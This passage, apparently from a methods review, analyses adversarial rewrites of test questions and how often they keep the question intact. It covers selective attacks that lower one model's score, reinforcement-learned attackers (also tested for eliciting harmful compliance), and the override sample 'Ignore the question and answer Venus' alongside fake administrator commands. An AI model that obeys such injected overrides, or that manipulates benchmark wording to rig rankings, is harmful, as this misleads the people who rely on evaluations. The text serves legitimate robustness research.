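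An attack on the questions themselves can favour one competitor over another. Dubrovsky and colleagues looked for rewrites of MMLU questions that make a chosen target model fail while two reference models carry on as before. Write Q for the original question, Q′ for the rewrite and y for the right answer. A selective rewrite must meet three conditions:

- the target model answers y to Q
- the target model gives some other answer to Q′
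- each reference model answers y to both Q and Q′

They used the 285 questions of MMLU's development set, five for each of the 57 subjects. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, small open models that they could run themselves, so they had the exact probability of each answer letter to guide the search. After trying many attacks from a standard software package, they kept BAE and DeepWordBug, which looked most promising for lowering one model's score more than the others'.

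The researchers first ran both attacks without the conditions on the reference models, so the search considered only the target. They then gave the resulting questions to all three models. The table shows the accuracies for BAE.

| Target of the attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original questions) | 59% | 69% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 64% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 53% | 69% |
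| Qwen2-7B | 51% | 60% | 52% |

On the original questions, Qwen2-7B leads Llama-3.1-8B by five points. On questions rewritten to lower Qwen2-7B's score, it trails by eight points, and on questions rewritten to lower Llama-3.1-8B's score, it leads by 16. Because the ranking depends largely on which model is targeted, these rewrites can't show which model is more robust. They do show that someone who can alter a test's wording could change its ranking.

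With only 285 questions, sampling error is large. If we treat the scores as independent, the original five-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about seven points, and the later eight-point gap has one of about eight. The true margins may be smaller because all the models answered the same questions. Qwen2-7B's fall of 22 points is far too large to be sampling error, but its rank before and after the attack is less certain.

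The swap is also uncertain because Dubrovsky and colleagues report two different accuracies for Qwen2-7B after the same unconstrained BAE attack. The first is 52%, but the figure is 69% in a second experiment, on models of different sizes from the same family. The figures for DeepWordBug also differ, at 59% and 74%. Both higher values match Qwen2-7B's scores on questions rewritten against Llama-3.1-8B, so somebody may have copied the wrong row. If 69% were correct, Qwen2-7B would have stayed ahead.

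The researchers then added the conditions on the reference models. The clearest result came when BAE targeted Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 74% and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 69% to 71%.

Other results from this run are hard to use. Seven of its 18 accuracies come only from college chemistry questions, as the researchers note, and they promise full results later. But most of the changes printed beside these seven are differences from the score on all 285 questions. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, appears to lose 37 points, but that is the difference between its 69% on all subjects and its 32% on chemistry. The model may be worse at chemistry. Also, when Qwen2-7B was the target, Mistral-7B lost eight points on the full set, which the conditions should have prevented.

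The rewritten questions may also differ in meaning from the originals. In their conclusion, Dubrovsky and colleagues call the edits "semantically valid", but they attribute Qwen's large losses to its sensitivity to "meaning-modifying word substitutions". If a substitution changes a question's meaning, the old answer key may no longer apply. They also found edits that put an out-of-place word such as "altitude" into a technical question, and one that replaced the closing cue "Answer:" with "note". Changing the cue leaves the question intact, but it could lead the model to use its single output token for something other than a letter.

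Their third experiment replaced single-word edits with whole paraphrases. A language model wrote several paraphrases of each question, and the researchers scored each one on whether the target model answered it incorrectly and whether the reference models kept their original answers. They then trained the paraphrasing model on these results to produce more paraphrases like the high-scoring ones, and repeated the cycle.

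This approach had a smaller effect. The main text names Qwen2.5-7B as the target, but the appendix names Qwen3-8B. The target's accuracy fell from 81% to 75% with paraphrases from the untrained writer, and to 71% after the writer had three rounds of training. The published samples look faithful. One question asks for an example of a device on the Internet of Things, and its paraphrases ask for the same thing in slightly different words. When the researchers relaxed the requirement that the reference models keep their answers, the paraphrases often drifted away from the original questions. This fits the idea that the reference models also act as a rough check on content.

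Dubrovsky and colleagues also reversed the goal and trained the writer to raise the target's score. The score rose from 81% to 86%, but only when they gave almost no weight to the other models, and Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 21 points.

### Attackers that learn from the victim

TextFooler and BERT-Attack propose the same candidates whatever model they face. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, described an attacker that learns from its victim by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. The attacker is a BERT model that proposes replacement tokens. In training, it replaces tokens at random positions and receives this reward:

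reward = α × (fall in the victim's confidence in the right answer) + (1 − α) × (similarity of the two texts)

The Universal Sentence Encoder computes the similarity term, and the weight α balances causing errors against keeping the meaning. Chen and colleagues settled on α = 1, which removes the similarity term, so training does not reward the attacker for preserving meaning. A budget of three tokens per text limits the change instead. The researchers measure similarity afterwards, and they acknowledge that nothing keeps the rewrites grammatical.

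After training, the attack works much like TextFooler. It ranks the tokens by importance, tries up to 40 replacements for each of the top three, and keeps those that lower the victim model's confidence most.

Chen and colleagues tested this attack on BERT classifiers for the premise-and-hypothesis task. On three versions of the task, it lowered accuracy to between 0.8% and 2.0%, using 13 to 16 queries per item. TextFooler lowered accuracy to between 4.0% and 9.6%. The same search with an untrained BERT lowered it to between 2.1% and 5.7%, so most of the drop comes from the search, and training adds a few points.

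In one of their examples, the attacker replaced the full stop after "people" with a "g". The classifier had been 92% confident that the premise supported the hypothesis, but after the change it wrongly judged that the premise neither supported nor contradicted it. An attacker that can change up to three tokens and isn't rewarded for preserving meaning can also change what a short hypothesis claims. Accuracy after the attack doesn't distinguish these changes in meaning from the classifier's mistakes.

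They also ran the attack on chat models, including GPT-5.4-mini, to see whether it made them comply with harmful requests. Those tests measure refusals and have no answer key, so they don't show whether the attack lowers scores on knowledge tests.

### Making a question more ambiguous

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Ambiguity*, come closer to a knowledge test. They attack commonsense questions, and language models do the rewriting. The method keeps a list of candidate rewrites, picks the most promising one, has it rewritten in several ways and adds the results to the list. It judges how promising a candidate is by some mix of three distances:

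- how many edits separate it from the original question
- how far it lies from the average of the paraphrases, as an embedding model places them
- how far the victim's answer is from a particular wrong answer

For the three OpenAI models they attacked, guidance by the victim's answer alone generally worked best.

The rewriting has three levels. At the lowest, one model makes a light paraphrase. At the middle, two models each write a version and a third combines them. At the highest, several models borrow from one another's versions before a final merge. Wang, Li and colleagues found that repeated rewriting tends to converge on similar wordings, so their method shifts towards the higher levels as the rewrites become more alike.

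To preserve the meaning, a language model first extracts the subject, main action and intent of the original question, and the rewriters must keep all three. If a rewrite changes the meaning, a model receives both versions and an instruction to restore the original meaning.

The test set has 128 questions. With up to 20 attempts per question and the best of three schedules for moving between levels, the success rates were 39.8% for GPT-4.1, 44.9% for GPT-4o, 43.8% for GPT-3.5, 73.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.8% for Llama2-13B. An attack succeeds if a checker marks the model's answer to the rewrite as wrong, so questions the model already missed would also count unless the researchers had removed them. The tests excluded reasoning models, which now lead most benchmarks.

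Against GPT-4.1, the success rate rose from 23.8% after five attempts to 39.8% after twenty. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success on every question, the rate after twenty would have been about 66%. The shortfall suggests that the attack succeeds quickly on some questions and rarely on others. Twenty attempts also took an average of 466 calls to language models, whereas PromptAttack's ensemble generates nine rewrites.

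The main difficulty is that the rewriters are told to make prompts ambiguous and indirect while preserving their intent. For example, the rewrite "Which planet in the Solar System completes its turn in the least time?" keeps the subject and much of the wording, and a model could easily judge that it preserves the intent. But "turn" can mean an orbit, which makes Mercury the right answer, or a rotation, which makes it Jupiter. The attack would still count Jupiter as an error.

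## When is a rewritten question still the same question?

Researchers use at least three criteria for what counts as the same question, and whether an ambiguous rewrite such as "completes its turn in the least time" keeps the content depends on which criterion is used.

### Three criteria

The strictest criterion is sameness of meaning, which researchers often check through entailment. One statement entails another if it cannot be true while the other is false, and two statements mean the same if each entails the other. Questions are neither true nor false, but two questions mean the same if they would have the same answer whatever the facts were. A looser criterion requires only that the right answer stay the same given the actual facts. A third, used in Brittlebench by Romanou and colleagues, requires that the rewrite keep both the right answer and all the needed information.

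| Rewrite of the planet question | Same meaning? | Same right answer? | Same answer and needed information kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which planet in the Solar System takes the least time to orbit the Sun? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neptune has rings. Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest year? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which planet in the Solar System is the smallest? | No | Yes | Depends on the reading |
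| Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest? | No | Yes, if the reader guesses "year" | No |
| Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day? | No | No | No |

If a rewrite must mean the same as the original question, it can't include the sentence about Neptune, because the original doesn't imply that Neptune has rings. This rule is stricter than many testers want, since real prompts often contain irrelevant remarks. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) checks entailment in only one direction for most rewrites, so the new text must entail the original problem but can add to it.

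Checking only that the original and rewritten questions have the same right answer is too lax for a knowledge test. "Which planet has the shortest year?" and "Which planet is the smallest?" are both answered by Mercury, but a model may be able to answer one and not the other. Suppose a rewrite replaces the first question with the second. The rule that a rewrite must keep the information needed to answer "the question" excludes this change if "the question" means the original one, because the rewrite no longer mentions years. If it means the new question, the rule allows the change. The difference hardly matters for typos, which rarely turn one sensible question into another, but a language model that paraphrases whole questions can easily do so.

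### Why one word matters more in a factual question

Changing a few pixels in a photograph rarely changes what it shows, but most edits to a sentence change its meaning, as Jia and Liang (2017) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Their example is a sentence saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880. Replacing the name and the last digit of the year produces a sentence that looks much the same but describes a different man and date.

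A small edit is less likely to reverse the meaning of a film review, because many of its words express the same opinion. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited reviews and other texts by hand until the right label changed. To make one negative review positive, they had to change several phrases. A "promising" premise became "perfect", "copious" gags became "hilarious", and a failure to connect with the audience became a deep connection. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, they changed only "once" to "before", which reversed the order of two events. The planet question is like the astronaut sentence, because its answer depends on "shortest" and "year", and a reader couldn't tell from the rest of the question that either word had changed.

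Changing one detail can also turn a long text into a different question. *MedEinst* (2026), a test of medical diagnosis, includes two versions of a long case description with identical symptoms but one different entry in the patient's history. One version lists an earlier collapsed lung and the other an earlier blood clot in a deep vein. Romanou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked their own typos, deletions and split words. The few rewrites that broke a question had damaged a logical or relational word, a mathematical symbol or a scientific term. For example, splitting "greater than" can break a comparison.

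A better measure of similarity would not remove the problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved that building a measure that always places inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different ones is as hard as solving the task perfectly. With such a measure, one could answer any new question by copying the answer of the nearest solved one. In the planet example, recognizing that changing "year" to "day" changes the right answer requires knowing that Mercury doesn't also have the shortest day.

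### Five kinds of change

Changes to a test item fall into five kinds, which measure different things:

| Change | Example | Right answer | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content kept | "takes the least time to orbit the Sun" for "has the shortest year" | Mercury | Sensitivity to wording |
| Irrelevant text added | "Neptune has rings." | Mercury | Ability to pick out what matters |
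| Misleading hint or contrary instruction added | "My teacher thinks it's Venus." | Mercury | Whether the model sticks to the right answer under pressure |
| Content altered, key updated | "day" for "year", with Jupiter in the key | Jupiter | Whether the model notices the change and knows the other fact |
| Content altered, old key kept | "day" for "year", with Mercury in the key | Jupiter | Nothing useful, since a correct answer loses the point |

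Only the altered question scored with the old answer key is an error in the test. The other four are legitimate, but a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Adding "My teacher thinks it's Venus" to a question whose answer is Mercury gives the model a misleading hint but leaves the facts unchanged. Adding "Suppose Venus orbited the Sun in 50 days" alters the question, because it changes the facts and makes Venus the right answer. If a user instead adds "Ignore the question and answer Venus", a model that replies "Venus" may know the answer is Mercury and be following the instruction. The test then measures which instruction the model follows, so its score is weak evidence of what the model knows about astronomy.

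Making a question unanswerable changes both its content and its answer key. "Which planet did my teacher pick?" has no right answer among the four options, so the correct response is "can't tell." If a test accepts only a letter, it must include that response as an option, or even a model that detects the problem will be marked wrong.

Updating the answer key can also introduce errors if the edit did not change the right answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of clinical questions, six models wrote 900 edits that were supposed to change the right answer while altering the question as little as possible. About 670 of these edits were invalid, judging by the published percentages. Most often, the model made a medically reasonable change that did not alter the answer. A tester who trusted such edits and changed the key would mark correct answers wrong. Gardner and colleagues recommend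 that experts write these edits, because a program that could write them reliably would already have to be able to perform the task.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model is oversensitive if its answer changes when it should stay the same, and overstable if its answer stays the same when it should change. Jia and Liang used this distinction to explain why their attack on reading-comprehension models differed from attacks on image classifiers. The models had to answer a question by copying a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. The attack adds a distractor, a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it:

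1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. It combines them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard sentences that contradict the right answer.
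5. The program tries each remaining sentence at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

Across sixteen models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures how much the words of a model's answer overlap with those of the right one. In another version, Jia and Liang added one of the approved sentences at random instead of selecting one adversarially. The published scores for that version average 46.6, so about 10 of the 39 points lost came from adversarial selection and the rest from the added sentences themselves. People's scores fell much less, from 92.6 to 89.2 with the random sentence. In a sample of 100 added sentences, Jia and Liang found only one that conflicted with the right answer.

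Jia and Liang diagnosed overstability, although this looks like oversensitivity by the definitions above, because the models' answers changed while the right answer stayed the same. They based the diagnosis on how the models went wrong. In 96.6% of the failures of the four models they studied most closely, the model took its answer from the added sentence, for example by treating a statement about NBC and foreign television as if it answered a question about ABC and domestic television. A changed answer alone therefore doesn't show which weakness caused it.

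A more direct test for overstability is to change what the question asks and see whether the model's answer follows. Gardner and colleagues call a group of such edits around one original item a contrast set. One for the planet question could include "the second-shortest year" (Venus) and "the shortest day" (Jupiter). They score models as follows:

contrast consistency = sets in which the model answers every version correctly, including the original ÷ all sets

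The experts write the edits without looking at a model's answers, which avoids adversarial selection. Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "almost the methodological opposite" of these edits, because they are meant to change the model's answer without changing the correct one.

Researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested strong models of the time, which scored 5 to 26 points lower on the edited items than on the original tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, and the model answered every question correctly in only 59.0% of the contrast sets. When the researchers tested one another on four of the datasets, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the models probably lost only a small part of their accuracy because the edited items were harder.

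Consistency should be interpreted with care because it falls as the sets get larger. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each of three versions correctly gets all three right only 51% of the time. BoolQ has nearly five edited items per set, and independent errors at the observed rates would have given a consistency of about 17%. The actual consistency was 59%, so the model's errors were concentrated in a minority of the sets.

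On a knowledge test, a model can also fail an edited item because it lacks the relevant fact. A BoolQ passage contains the information needed for the answer, but the planet question doesn't include how fast Jupiter rotates. A model that answers "Mercury" to the question about the shortest day may have overlooked the edit, while one that answers "Mars" has more likely noticed the edit and got the fact wrong.

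### Why training against one can worsen the other

Suppose a developer trains a model to give the same answer to every text that differs from the original by no more than a set number of words. Any limit high enough to include the paraphrase of the planet question also includes the one-word change to "shortest day", so the model would learn to answer "Mercury" to both. With a lower limit, the model avoids that mistake but can still fail on the paraphrase.

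Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this trade-off on images of handwritten digits. One model was mathematically guaranteed to classify at least 87% of the test images correctly even if the brightness of each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered 100 images within that limit, trying to turn each digit into another one. The model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, but they matched the labels that human raters gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, the model's answers matched the human raters' labels 12% of the time.

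Models without this kind of training did better on such images. On only the altered images that people read as a new digit, an undefended model agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five models trained or designed to resist small changes. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found a similar effect in text classifiers. Training them against rewrites that keep the right label could make them more likely to miss rewrites that change it. They proposed training on both kinds.

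A model trained on one attack may also learn only patterns specific to that attack. Jia and Liang retrained a reading-comprehension model on automatically written distractors, and its score under their attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) reports the same problem and recommends more varied distractors.

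### Seven changes to arithmetic problems

Golsefid's study covers four of the five kinds of change in one test. A language model wrote 5,673 rewrites of 100 grade-school arithmetic problems, and 4,473 of them passed automatic checks. Six of the seven families of change leave the right answer unchanged, and the seventh makes the problem unanswerable.

The table gives accuracy on the original problems and a weighted score, called stability, for each family:

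stability = sum of (score × share of text changed) ÷ sum of (share of text changed)

On a single test, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. For unanswerable problems, a language model grades how clearly the response indicates that there is no answer. Heavily changed problems have more weight, so comparisons with the unweighted first row are approximate.

| Change | Tests | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
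|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 573 | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 751 | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Layout | 818 | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 605 | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Extra background on the topic | 737 | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 600 | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
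| Unanswerable problem | 389 | 69.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% | 76.8% |

On the first five families, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no more than three points below their baselines. The two weaker models struggled with different changes, a difference that an average over all the families would hide. GPT-4o-mini lost over 20 points when the problem contained extra text, which hardly affected Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini lost 25 points to misspellings and noise.

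Conflicting instructions lowered every model's score by 11 to 20 points. The instructions ranged from mild suggestions with words like "perhaps" to text posing as an administrator's command. GPT-4o-mini fell below 80% of its baseline accuracy when the added text only hinted at a wrong operation, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell that far only with the strongest commands. A model that follows a fake administrator's command may still be able to do the sum, so this loss shouldn't count as lost arithmetic skill.

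How often the models recognised that a problem was unanswerable depended on the reason it couldn't be answered. They recognised missing information 92% to 95% of the time and recognised fabricated evidence 78% to 90% of the time. They did worse on values that nobody can know yet (36% to 74%) and on made-up entities (33% to 67%). When a problem rested on an impossible premise, Phi-4-mini recognised it 47% of the time and the other three models only 7% to 8%. They usually did the arithmetic and returned a number.

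The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the models to return a final numerical answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the same models nearly always objected to missing information. Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini graded all the responses to unanswerable problems, including its own. Golsefid acknowledges that the grades need checking against human judgments.

### Programming problems with the old answers

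Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, mixed rewrites that preserve a problem's content with rewrites that reverse its task. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 100 programming problems in seven ways each, then ran the programs that the tested models wrote on test cases with known outputs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also one of the tested models, rated how well each kind of rewrite preserved the original's logic on a scale from 1 to 10. Retelling the problem as a story scored 8.89, while reversing the task, for example by replacing "maximize" with "minimize", scored 1.83.

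Accuracy fell on the reversed tasks, from 95.0% to 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 90.0% to 15.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, many of the test cases still had the outputs of the original problems. One problem asked for the number of passengers older than 60, and its rewrite asked for the number aged 60 or younger. For passengers aged 75, 92 and 40, the right answer to the rewrite is 1, but the test case still had the original answer, 2. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek-14B were marked wrong for following the new wording, while Qwen2.5-Coder solved the original problem and was marked correct.

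The expected outputs also differed between models. On another rewritten problem, Llama and Gemini both produced 3, the right answer to the new wording, but the expected output was 3 for Llama and 0 for Gemini.

Roh and colleagues discuss this mismatch and say the scores on reversed tasks don't reflect genuine ability. They still conclude that reversing a task exposes a "critical blind spot" in the models' reasoning. Their examples include real failures, such as programs that reversed only part of the task. But the accuracy figures can't show how common such failures are, because the test cases marked some correct programs as wrong and passed some that ignored the change.

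One of the supposedly harmless changes may also alter the question. Roh and colleagues describe the "distracting constraints" they added, such as a statement that the input is a palindrome, as logically inert. But a programmer could reasonably rely on that statement and write a simpler program that fails on test inputs that aren't palindromes. Claude's average preservation rating for these rewrites was only 3.82.

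The results for content-preserving rewrites are also uncertain because the reported figures conflict. For problems retold as stories, Claude's accuracy is 63.4% in the summary by type of rewrite. In the breakdown by difficulty, it is below 50% at every level, which works out to 41% overall. For Llama 3.1 8B, the summary shows a gain of 25.7 points from the stories, but the breakdown implies a gain of only 3. Claude lost accuracy in both sets of figures, but the size of the loss is unclear.

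### Medical questions with a new right answer

A tester can also change the options in a multiple-choice item and leave the question as it is. If "None of the other answers" replaces "Mercury" among the options, B is still the correct letter, but the model now has to reject Venus, Mars and Jupiter. The content of the correct option has changed, so this counts as altered content with an updated key.

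Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this to 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, and the researchers kept the 68 that passed. Without this check, as many as 32 questions could have had a wrong or disputable answer marked as correct.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini and from 81% to 43% for Llama-3.3-70B. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how much. With only 68 questions, the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's 9-point loss runs from 3 to 19 points.

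Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a loss of accuracy suggests that models rely on familiar answer patterns. That may be partly right, but the new option also changes the task. A model can often answer the original by choosing the best of the listed treatments, even without high confidence that the treatment is right. The altered version requires enough confidence to reject every listed treatment.

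Models may also be biased against this option. *None of the Others* (2025) reports that the same replacement lowered accuracy on MMLU and a Spanish university entrance test by 10% to 92.5% in relative terms. Some models scored below random guessing. Lack of knowledge alone would only lower accuracy to chance, so these models must have been avoiding the new option. The paper suggests that they learned from their training data that "none of the others" is rarely the right choice.

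Another approach is to change the facts of a medical case. For *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children. The second case in each pair changes as few facts as possible while leading to a different diagnosis, so the correct answer changes too. The main measure is the share of altered cases that a model gets wrong after diagnosing the original correctly. It was 25.6% for GPT-5.4, 25.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50.4% for GLM-5.

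Adewuyi and colleagues call the error rate on the altered cases the "bias trap rate" and connect it with fixation, in which a model repeats its first diagnosis although the facts have changed. But the rate includes any wrong diagnosis, and the models also made many mistakes on the original cases. GPT-5.4 got 25.6% of the altered cases wrong, only slightly more than the 22.6% it got wrong on the originals.

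The detailed counts for GPT-4o, which could look up medical reference texts, also show little sign of fixation. In one set-up, it missed 39% of the altered cases after getting the original right and 42% after getting it wrong. If fixation caused many of the errors, the first figure would probably be higher than the second, although differences in difficulty between pairs could hide this. A direct test would count how often a model repeats the original diagnosis on the altered case.

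## How many successful attacks leave the question intact?

An attack reveals a real error only if its rewrite leaves the original question intact. When researchers checked apparently successful attacks, the share that met this condition ranged from almost none to nearly all, depending on the kind of rewrite and which model wrote it. They checked attacks on film reviews, pairs of sentences and factual claims, but not multiple-choice questions, so we can't infer from their results how often attacks on a knowledge test change its questions.

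### Five checks and their weaknesses

| Check | What it looks at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edit limit | The share of words that changed | Ignores which words they were |
| Embedding similarity | The distance between vectors that represent the two texts | One decisive word barely moves the score |
| Entailment model | Whether one statement follows from the other | Needs statements, and a question isn't one |
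| Model judge | A language model's verdict on the two texts | Can accept a plausible text with another meaning |
| Human annotators | People's ratings, or their answers to the rewritten item | Slow and costly, and people make mistakes too |

The 15% limit from Wang and colleagues allows "year" to be replaced with "day", because that changes only one word in ten. It excludes the faithful paraphrase "Which planet in the Solar System takes the least time to orbit the Sun?", which replaces three of the ten words and adds four. Wang and colleagues apply the limit only to attacks on single words. For attacks that rewrite a whole sentence, they keep the versions with the highest BERTScore.

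Embedding similarity allows longer paraphrases, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. Xu and colleagues raised PromptAttack's minimum BERTScore to 0.95 on the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and the attack still succeeded almost 48% of the time. The high threshold shows only that the rewrites closely resemble the originals, though Xu and colleagues take the result as a sign of high fidelity.

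Similarity scores also work badly for misspellings. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, point out that a spelling such as "mor0ns" is unlike the correct English that embedding models mostly learn from. They add that earlier researchers generally assumed, without testing, that character attacks such as TextBugger and DeepWordBug preserved meaning. They give "dub" for "dumb" as an example of an edit that may distort it.

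An entailment model is better suited to catching a changed word, because "Mercury has the shortest day" doesn't follow from "Mercury has the shortest year". But someone must first combine the test question and its answer into a statement. The model will also reject the faithful paraphrase unless it has learned that a year is one orbit of the Sun.

Model judges and people could in principle catch any change of meaning, but whether they do depends largely on what they are asked. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) warn in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. They recommend asking whether the changes preserve the original meaning.

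### What annotators rejected in AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that around 90% of the examples from existing attacks change the meaning or mislead human annotators. Their appendix supports a weaker claim. It lists why they discarded rewrites from five word-level attacks. All of these rewrites had fooled the model they were made for. The table averages these figures over the five tasks.

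| Outcome | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|
| Did not also fool the other two models | 54.6% |
| Changed more than 15% of the words | 25.9% |
| Fewer than four of five annotators agreed on a label | 7.7% |
| Annotators agreed on a label other than the original | 4.6% |
| Passed every check | 7.2% |

Most of the roughly 90% therefore failed for reasons that have little to do with meaning. A rewrite could keep the question's meaning and still fail because it fooled only one model. Annotators saw only the rewrites that had fooled three models and stayed within the word limit, about a fifth of the total, and rejected 63% of them. The figures don't show how annotators would have judged the rest.

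The rejection rate also depended on the attack. By the same calculation, annotators rejected 37% of the rewrites they saw from TextBugger, which makes typos, compared with 66% from TextFooler, which swaps synonyms, and 70% from BERT-Attack. Readers can usually recover the original word from a typo, but not from a substitute with a different meaning.

Some rejections reflect the annotators' mistakes. On unaltered items, individual annotators agreed with the official label 80% to 89% of the time, depending on the task. If their mistakes were independent, roughly 10% to 25% of unaltered items would fail the requirement that at least four out of five annotators choose the official label.

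Attacks that insert grammatical mistakes preserved labels much better in an earlier check. For *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020), two of the researchers labelled 200 items before and after an attack on BERT. They gave the same label both times to 87.5% of the sentence pairs and 88% of the film reviews. They were judging their own method, but they found no sign of the widespread damage that AdvGLUE's annotators found in synonym swaps.

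### Stricter thresholds and fewer successes

Morris and colleagues tested two synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on models that classify reviews. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Crowdworkers rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below 4, the rating for "agree".

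To find settings that people would accept, the researchers then collected ratings at different levels of similarity. They used these ratings to raise TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences. They also added a grammar checker but kept the search procedure the same. The attacks targeted a BERT classifier trained for each dataset.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before and after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
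|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Stricter thresholds also block faithful rewrites, so this result doesn't prove that about 90% of TextFooler's successes were invalid. The paper prints ten randomly chosen attacks. In one, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which removes the criticism. In another, it changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which makes little difference. The stricter attack failed on both reviews. TextFooler's success rate with faithful rewrites therefore probably lies between the rates in the two columns.

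Of the three rules, the minimum similarity for swapped words had by far the largest effect. Removing it alone raised success rates to between 53% and 87%, while removing only the grammar checker raised them by less than two percentage points.

The audit also reversed a published ranking. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than the GeneticAttack paper had reported for its own method. When Morris and colleagues applied the same strict rules to both search methods, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, at 12.0% against 10.6%. They conclude that TextFooler's lead came from looser rules about which words it could use.

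### Checking a claim piece by piece

The early audits mostly concern small edits and classifiers from around 2020. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited rewrites by language models in fact verification, a task that is closer to a knowledge test. A model called a verifier reads a claim and a passage of evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. An attacker rewrites a false claim so that the verifier no longer answers "refuted". The attack is valid only if the rewrite still makes the same false claim.

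The researchers took 400 refuted claims from FEVER, a fact-verification benchmark, and had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrite every claim in five ways, for a total of 4,000 rewrites. They tested these on two verifiers trained on FEVER, one built on Gemma-7B and one on the much smaller BERT. The rewriting models had the evidence but no feedback from the verifiers, and they made only one attempt at each rewrite. The results count only the claims that each verifier had classified correctly in their original form, 375 for Gemma-7B and 331 for BERT.

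AtomEval checks a rewrite as follows:

1. An extractor, a version of Llama-3-8B trained on 2,000 hand-annotated texts, splits the original claim into atoms. An atom is a single statement with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that decide whether it is true, such as dates, quantities, negation or the word "only".
2. The extractor does the same to the rewrite.
3. An entailment model checks whether each atom of the original follows from something in the rewrite. Explicit rules also compare dates, quantities, months and words such as "only".
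4. The rewrite passes this preservation gate if every atom of the original has survived.

The claim "*Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010", for example, could be split into one atom for the country and one for the year. A rewrite that changes the year to 2007 loses the second atom and fails.

The gate works in one direction only. A rewrite may add new material, provided the original claim is still there. The main result then counts only the rewrites that pass:

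valid attack success rate = rewrites that change the verifier's "refuted" and pass the gate ÷ claims the verifier originally got right

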